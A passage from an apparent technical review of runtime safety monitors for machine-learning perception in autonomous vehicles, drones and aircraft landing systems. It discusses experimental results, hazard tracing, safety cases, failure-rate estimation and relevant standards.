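|---|---|---|---|
| Any detection error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside by the first score, but by the second it prevented only half of the accidents and took away 80% of the driving time. The loss was so large partly because the simulated car never set off again after an alarm, so one false alarm early in a run lost the rest of the run. A monitor that released the brakes afterwards would have lost less driving time. A frame-by-frame score leaves out how the car reacts to an alarm, even though that reaction is part of the design.

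### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues tested all three substitutes on the runway problem. Their data came from LARD, a public collection of landing images, and they used only its synthetic ones, made with Google Earth Studio. The stated ODD had four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The runway is fully visible.
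- It is clear daylight, without fog or rain.

The cone sets ranges for six quantities. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees.

Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%, were inside the cone. LARD exists for this task, so the mismatch shows that two groups can use the phrase "landing approach" and still choose different ranges for deciding which images belong in the data. The cone was also the only condition the researchers could check automatically, because the images came without weather or lighting records. Without this check, they would have trained the network on thousands of images from outside its stated conditions. The OOD monitor would then have learned to treat those images as normal, while the ODD monitor rejected them.

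The researchers discarded the other 36%. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The monitors worked in sequence:

| Monitor | Signal | Rejects the image if |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Position and attitude of the aircraft | The aircraft is outside the cone |
| OOD | Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges | Any of the four is outside its usual range in training |
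| OMS | Values from the layer before the network's output | A detection's values are outside every box |

The test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that the network had never seen, with one runway in each image. An output counted as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered, a stricter limit than the usual 50%. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

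The first three measures in the table below are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, shows how many of the rejected images the network had got wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
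| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard nearly in half. The three kinds caught largely different errors, which supports Dario and colleagues' conclusion that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 39% of the images the network had handled correctly, or 31.1% of all images.

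The last column is more discouraging. The network was wrong on 20% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would also find the network wrong on 20% of those it rejected. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than that. The OMS monitor did clearly better, but the network was right on more than half of the images this monitor rejected. Much of the fall in residual hazard came from using fewer images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% before any were rejected.

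The ODD monitor may reject fewer good images in practice, because about a fifth of the test images were outside the cone and an aircraft on a normal approach should seldom leave it. The test also treats each image separately. An aircraft could probably cope with losing 39% of its good images if the losses were scattered through the approach, but not if they all fell in the last half-mile.

### Fog, noise and blur

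In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of the corruptions. The table gives five of the fifteen cases. "Caught" is the share of the network's errors that the monitor rejected, and "lost" is the share of its correct outputs that the monitor rejected.

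| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: caught / lost | OMS: caught / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% / over 99% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |

In each row, the OOD monitor rejected about the same share of correct outputs as of errors. It detected fog or noise in the image, which had little relation to whether the network's output was correct. Heavy fog raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 29%, but the monitor rejected nearly all outputs. Medium frosted blur raised the error rate more, yet the monitor accepted most outputs, probably because this blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, which leaves many edges.

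Dario and colleagues consider this serious drawback acceptable because such corruption is rare. It is also defensible for fog because the stated ODD excluded fog. The ODD monitor had no weather signal, so the OOD monitor in effect enforced a condition that the engineers had written down but could not check. The justification is weaker for light noise, since the network was still right about two thirds of the time.

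The OMS monitor did badly on noise. One likely reason is that it checks the values behind each detection, so if noise stops the network from detecting any runway, the monitor has nothing to check. The researchers recommend first filtering out obviously unusual images with an OOD monitor, then applying the OMS monitor to the rest.

### Other results from 2025 and 2026

ODD monitoring looks much more effective in the drone tests. Torens and colleagues made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Over all flights, 74% of the network's detections were real mannequins, and it found 51% of the mannequins. Within the ODD, these figures rose to 96% and 87%.

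The difference from the runway test probably comes from how far the drone went outside its limits. Six of the twelve flights were designed to break at least one limit, some by a lot, such as flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. These results support having limits, but they don't show whether 50 metres is a better limit than 60, or how often the monitor would reject images on an ordinary flight. Even within the ODD, the network missed about one mannequin in eight. That is far too many for a rule that nobody may be on the landing pad, and an ODD monitor would raise no alarm about these misses.

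A more recent runway monitor looks for evidence that the network has found the right things in the image. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, broke a network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. The images came from four sources, two simulators and two collections of satellite images. Patterns that behaved alike across all four counted as content, such as runway edges and markings, and the others counted as style, such as haze or colour. The monitor uses only 34 patterns, most of them content, and flags an image if too few of the features that matter are present. (They call this "out-of-model-scope" too, but mean that the network has not found enough relevant features, whether or not its answer is wrong.)

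On an artificial test set, the monitor scored an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it has a 96% chance of ranking a random bad image as more suspicious than a random good one. This is a strong result, and engineers can at least inspect what the patterns respond to. However, AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, so it doesn't show how much availability would be lost, and the result can't be compared with the box monitor's 6.6% loss.

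### Generic or hazard-specific detectors

The best argument for generic detectors is that they can catch problems nobody foresaw. A hazard table will probably not list tape on the lens, but an edge count can detect it. Engineers can also reuse a generic method on another network without repeating the hazard analysis. Tailored checks need an expert for each new task, and Ferreira and colleagues report that these checks seem to raise more false alarms.

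Generic detectors, however, treat all errors alike, even though some are more dangerous than others. If the runway network detects nothing, the landing system can detect that it has no position and hand over to the pilot. If the network draws a high-confidence box in the wrong place, the system may fly towards it. The runway experiment counts both as the same error. For the drone looking for people, missing a person is more dangerous than a false detection, which usually only delays the landing.

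A hazard-specific monitor for the runway could therefore focus on misplaced boxes. The ODD monitor already reads the aircraft's position and attitude, which software could use to estimate where the runway should appear in the image. Comparing this estimate with the network's box would test directly for the dangerous error. The comparison would need position data good enough for a rough check, and a fault in those data would affect both monitors. Limits on particular perception errors could then set the allowed mismatch at each distance.

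Some methods keep the generic signals but set the boundary by its consequences for safety. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the network does not endanger the system, and learns a monitor for it from counterexamples. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn readable rules that link conditions to errors. For example, a rule might classify perception as reliable on a city street in clear daylight with a certain image contrast. Engineers accept a set of conditions only if the estimated hazard rate, with an allowance for small samples, stays below a limit. On the driving data they tested, this monitor improved safety more than existing ones while keeping the system available.

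Present evidence supports using generic detectors for gross faults, such as a blurred lens or an aircraft far outside its approach cone, where a simple threshold separates good inputs from bad ones. These detectors are poor at identifying the remaining individual errors, and making them stricter mostly discards good outputs. How much that matters depends on what the system does after a rejection. A pilot who is three nautical miles from the runway has time to take over, but a sudden rejection at 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) could itself be a hazard.

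## Judging whether the monitor covers its hazards

A safety assessor who has to approve a monitor may receive a hazard table, some formulas, test results and perhaps a proof. Each supports a different part of the claim that the monitor will protect people, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

| Question | Evidence | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard list complete enough? | Analyses by separate teams; a check that every known incident matches a row | Hazards that nobody has thought of or met |
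| Does the formula imply the objective? | A written derivation; model checking; example traces | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Does the running code implement the formula? | Proofs about the code; tests with invalid inputs; timing measurements | Whether the formula is the right one |
| Do the assumptions hold in use? | Measurements on site; records from operation | Later changes and conditions not yet met |

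The hazard list is the hardest part to check. One rough method, adapted from how ecologists estimate animal populations, is to have two teams analyse the same robot separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 10 hazards, the other finds 9, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards, so its 9 may be about 60% of all the hazards, for a total of 15. Together the teams have found 13, so about two are probably missing. The real number of missing hazards is likely to be higher, because teams working from the same diagrams tend to overlook the same things.

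A wrong formula and a coding error can produce the same behaviour. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, found that a drone running ArduPilot could exceed its speed limit in normal operation, even though its speeds in the x and y directions each stayed below the limit. For example, a drone moving at 4 m/s in both directions is travelling at 5.7 m/s. A monitor that checked x and y separately would miss this violation even if its code had no bugs.

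Several other systems broke their limits when the commanded speed was negative or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero). Zizyte and colleagues suspect that naive comparisons in the code were the cause. A program that rejects a command only if "speed > limit" accepts −5, and it accepts NaN because that comparison is always false for NaN. A proof that treats speed as a real number would not reveal the NaN problem.

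*Monitoring ROS2* (2022) warns that errors in a monitor threaten the whole mission, which is one reason to generate the monitor's code with tools such as Ogma and Copilot.

### Tracing one hazard from analysis to test

An assessor can find many gaps by putting the whole derivation for a hazard in one table. The example below covers the airport robot and its prohibited zones. The analysis row, objective, formula and intervention come from Masson. The threshold uses the illustrative values from the earlier calculation, with a sensor reading every half-second, and the evidence column is invented.

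| Step | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis row | The operator loads the wrong map and the robot drives through a prohibited zone; high severity | HAZOP-UML table |
| Safety objective | The robot must not enter a prohibited zone | Agreement with the airport |
| Assumption: markings | The markings show the true boundary | Monthly inspection |
| Assumption: location | The robot knows its location to within 0.1 m | |
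| Assumption: brakes | The robot slows by at least 1 m/s² | Braking tests on dry and wet surfaces |
| Formula | d ≥ d_c | Derivation from the markings and location |
| Threshold | The monitor acts at d_c + 2.2 m | Calculation for 1.4 m/s and a 0.8-second delay |
| Intervention | Full stop, after which an operator restarts the robot | Model checking |
| Test | Load a map with a wrong boundary and drive towards the zone at full speed | 50 runs, no entry |

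Nobody has supplied evidence of how accurate the robot's location estimate is. If it were off by 2 metres, the monitor could act when the robot was only 0.2 metres from the zone. The robot needs up to 2.1 metres to stop, so it could end up 1.9 metres inside. The 50 successful runs don't rule this out, because the estimate may have been accurate on the night of the test. The engineers could measure the error in different places and weather, then enlarge the margin if necessary.

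Other blanks point to different problems. A hazard without a formula or an operating rule is uncovered. A threshold without a calculation may have been copied from another robot. If a formula has no analysis row, a later engineer may delete it because nobody recorded why it was there.

Many developers could not fill in such a table. Zizyte's team tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years, and most had no testable safety specification in their design documents.

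### Testing the whole chain

End-to-end tests run from sensor data or a physical situation to the machine's response. They can reveal mistakes that separate checks of the formula, code and brakes would miss, such as the monitor treating a distance in centimetres as metres.

One approach is to inject faults, as Gautham and colleagues did in the emergency-brake simulation. Zizyte and colleagues recorded the messages inside a robot during demonstrations and ordinary software tests, replayed them with individual values changed, and checked whether the robot broke any invariants. This keeps the messages in a realistic order while exposing the software to inputs its designers may not have expected.

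In the one system that came with a concrete safety specification, the testers found 22 of the 27 bugs only because they checked invariants. The other five caused crashes, which ordinary robustness tests would have found. In the four open-source systems, where the testers had to take invariants from public documentation, they found 9 of the 34 bugs only because they checked invariants. The bug counts are not strictly comparable, but a written specification probably gave the testers more to check.

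The tests also found that an assistance robot's arm could hit the robot's body. The developers received the report but did not fix the bug. The collision later happened in use and damaged the end of the arm beyond repair.

Testers can use the trace table to choose which faults to inject. For the airport robot, they could move a boundary on the map, add an error to the location, delay the readings and weaken the brakes. Each test should continue past the point where the assumption fails, so the assessor learns how much error the monitor can tolerate.

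Replaying a recorded incident tests the monitor on a situation that nobody designed for it. But the recorded vehicle does not respond when the monitor brakes, so testers need a simulation to work out what would have happened next. They should also measure how much room was left when the monitor acted:

room left = distance to the hazard − distance needed to stop

In the Tempe crash, the car was about 5 metres short of the room it needed when Uber's system recognised the emergency. A test report that counted only detections would record this as a success.

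To measure false alarms, testers can replay many hours of uneventful operation and count the alarms and the working time lost to them. They can then use residual hazard and availability cost, two metrics that Guerin and colleagues defined for learned components, to judge whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile.

A short test is weak evidence that failures are rare. After 50 independent runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Reducing this bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that simulation is similarly limited by how faithful its model is, and warns against assuming that evidence remains valid after a material change to the system.

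### Deriving monitors from a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers write it before deployment, so it relies on predictions that may turn out to be wrong. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) use the argument to work out what to monitor.

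They go through each claim, assumption and piece of evidence and ask what could foreseeably undermine it during operation. For each answer, they decide what to observe, how to judge it and when to respond. Their example is the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car:

| What could undermine the argument | What to monitor | When to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does worse than in testing | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | The rate is more than 10% above the test result |
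| The surroundings differ from those expected | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the test data |
| The camera has lost its calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months have passed |
| The car runs different software | Software version | Nobody has approved the version |

The detector in the example comfortably exceeded its safety requirement in testing. A 10% rise in misses would therefore not violate the requirement, but it would show engineers that their prediction was wrong. They would then look for every part of the argument that depends on that prediction. They might find that another sensor makes up for the misses, or they might have to lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or take the fleet off the road.

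These checks test assumptions that a safety monitor's thresholds depend on, so they are useful even though most are too slow to stop a car before a collision. At the airport, for instance, a monthly check of the robot's location error would show whether its 2.2-metre margin was still large enough.

The table's first row is as hard to monitor on the road as a missed-frame budget. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests monitoring substitutes such as the network's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. But a substitute may miss the same errors as the network, so a company would also need people to label a sample of recordings afterwards.

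The method is more systematic than choosing whatever signals are available, but it depends on a good safety case. If the engineers never wrote down that the road must be dry, the safety case won't prompt them to monitor rain. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave evaluation by independent engineers to later work.

Engineers can start the argument from templates in Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), including one for a system with a safety monitor and at least one learned component. The paper also has templates for "defeaters", which are reasons why an argument may fail. The University of York published version 1.1 of its *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues) in July 2026.

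### CUBICS: estimating failures by situation

A safety case may assume that a network detects people at a certain rate. The network can do much worse than its overall rate in some conditions, so *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates a separate rate for each situation.

They divide the operational design domain into situations such as "rain at night" and count the network's successes r and failures s in each. With their usual starting assumption of 50%, the estimates are:

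success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty is 1 with no data and falls as evidence accumulates. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the rates according to how often each situation occurs.

The researchers first simulated a component with known failure rates in eight situations. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true rates, but were less certain for rare situations. The simulated failures followed the method's assumptions exactly, so this tested the method under ideal conditions.

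They then applied it to YOLOv12, an object detector, using labelled driving images from the BDD100K collection. These are some of the results for detecting people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
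| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall rate doesn't show the problem in fog. The foggy images contain only 22 people, so the true rate there could plausibly be from about 10% to 44%. Even 44% is far below the average, which is a good reason to keep the car out of fog until somebody collects more data. The range may be too narrow, because several of those people could have been in the same image.

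For very rare situations, the estimate mostly reflects the starting assumption. For example, the images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula still gives a detection rate of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. An assessor should treat this estimate as missing data.

Mislabelled weather is a more serious problem. Herd and colleagues conclude that moderate mislabelling mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false confidence, but their formula suggests that it can when data are scarce. Mislabelling just 1% of the clear-day detections as foggy dawn would double the foggy estimate to about 50% and reduce its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. This would overstate both how well the network performs in fog and how thoroughly it was tested there.

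The detection rates also don't directly measure the probability of harm. They count a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car, and they treat misses as independent, although a network often misses the same person in frame after frame. To connect the method to a hazard, engineers could score each approach to a pedestrian as a whole, recording a failure if the network missed more frames than allowed. They would need far more data, because each approach would provide only one result.

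Using CUBICS on the road also requires someone to determine whether each output was correct. The current version never discounts old evidence, so if a camera deteriorated after a good first year, that year's results would still count in its favor. The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions produce 1,024. Herd and colleagues have tested the method on single components and plan to connect it to runtime monitors later.

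### What standards and regulators ask for

Current standards call for developers to justify their monitors but leave much of the method to them. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, first edition, June 2022) covers hazards that arise without a breakdown, such as when a detector performs poorly or the specification omits a case. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 gives guidance on design, testing and operation, and its clause on operation covers what to observe and a process for resolving issues.

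ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, first edition, December 2024) adapts both standards to AI. One clause covers deriving safety requirements, including metrics and thresholds, and another covers measures during operation. It leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. It states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI has so many uses and is changing so quickly, so developers must build an argument for their own project. ISO lists both documents as due for revision.

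The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, March 2023) covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics to consider. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects developers to add their own topics. The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so an assessor must judge whether the safety argument is good enough.

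The 2020 edition of UL 4600 requires both fault injection and runtime monitoring, including monitoring of the safety case's assumptions, according to Zizyte and colleagues. It does not require developers to run the monitor during the fault injection tests, but Zizyte and colleagues recommend doing so because it provides substantial evidence with little extra effort.

For unmanned aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is more specific about the monitor itself. It requires developers to define limits that keep the aircraft safe and to derive the monitor's threshold from them. Any violation of the limits counts as a failure of the monitoring system, whatever the main controller did.

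The standard also distinguishes the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem from those in which the recovery action works. The system covers only the conditions in which both are true. By this definition, Uber's car in Tempe was already outside its coverage when it recognised the emergency. ASTM describes one process for determining coverage but notes that the result depends heavily on the application. A separate safety assessment supplies the safety objectives and determines how rigorously developers must verify the monitor.

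The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules. In November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, which were open for comment for three months. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's approach requires developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the AI component is meant to operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that developers have no further guidance on how to do this, and proposes a method. A monitor that checks those conditions depends directly on how developers define them. For a limit such as the 50-metre maximum height in Torens and colleagues' drone tests, an assessor would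 need evidence that the network detects people reliably enough at that height.
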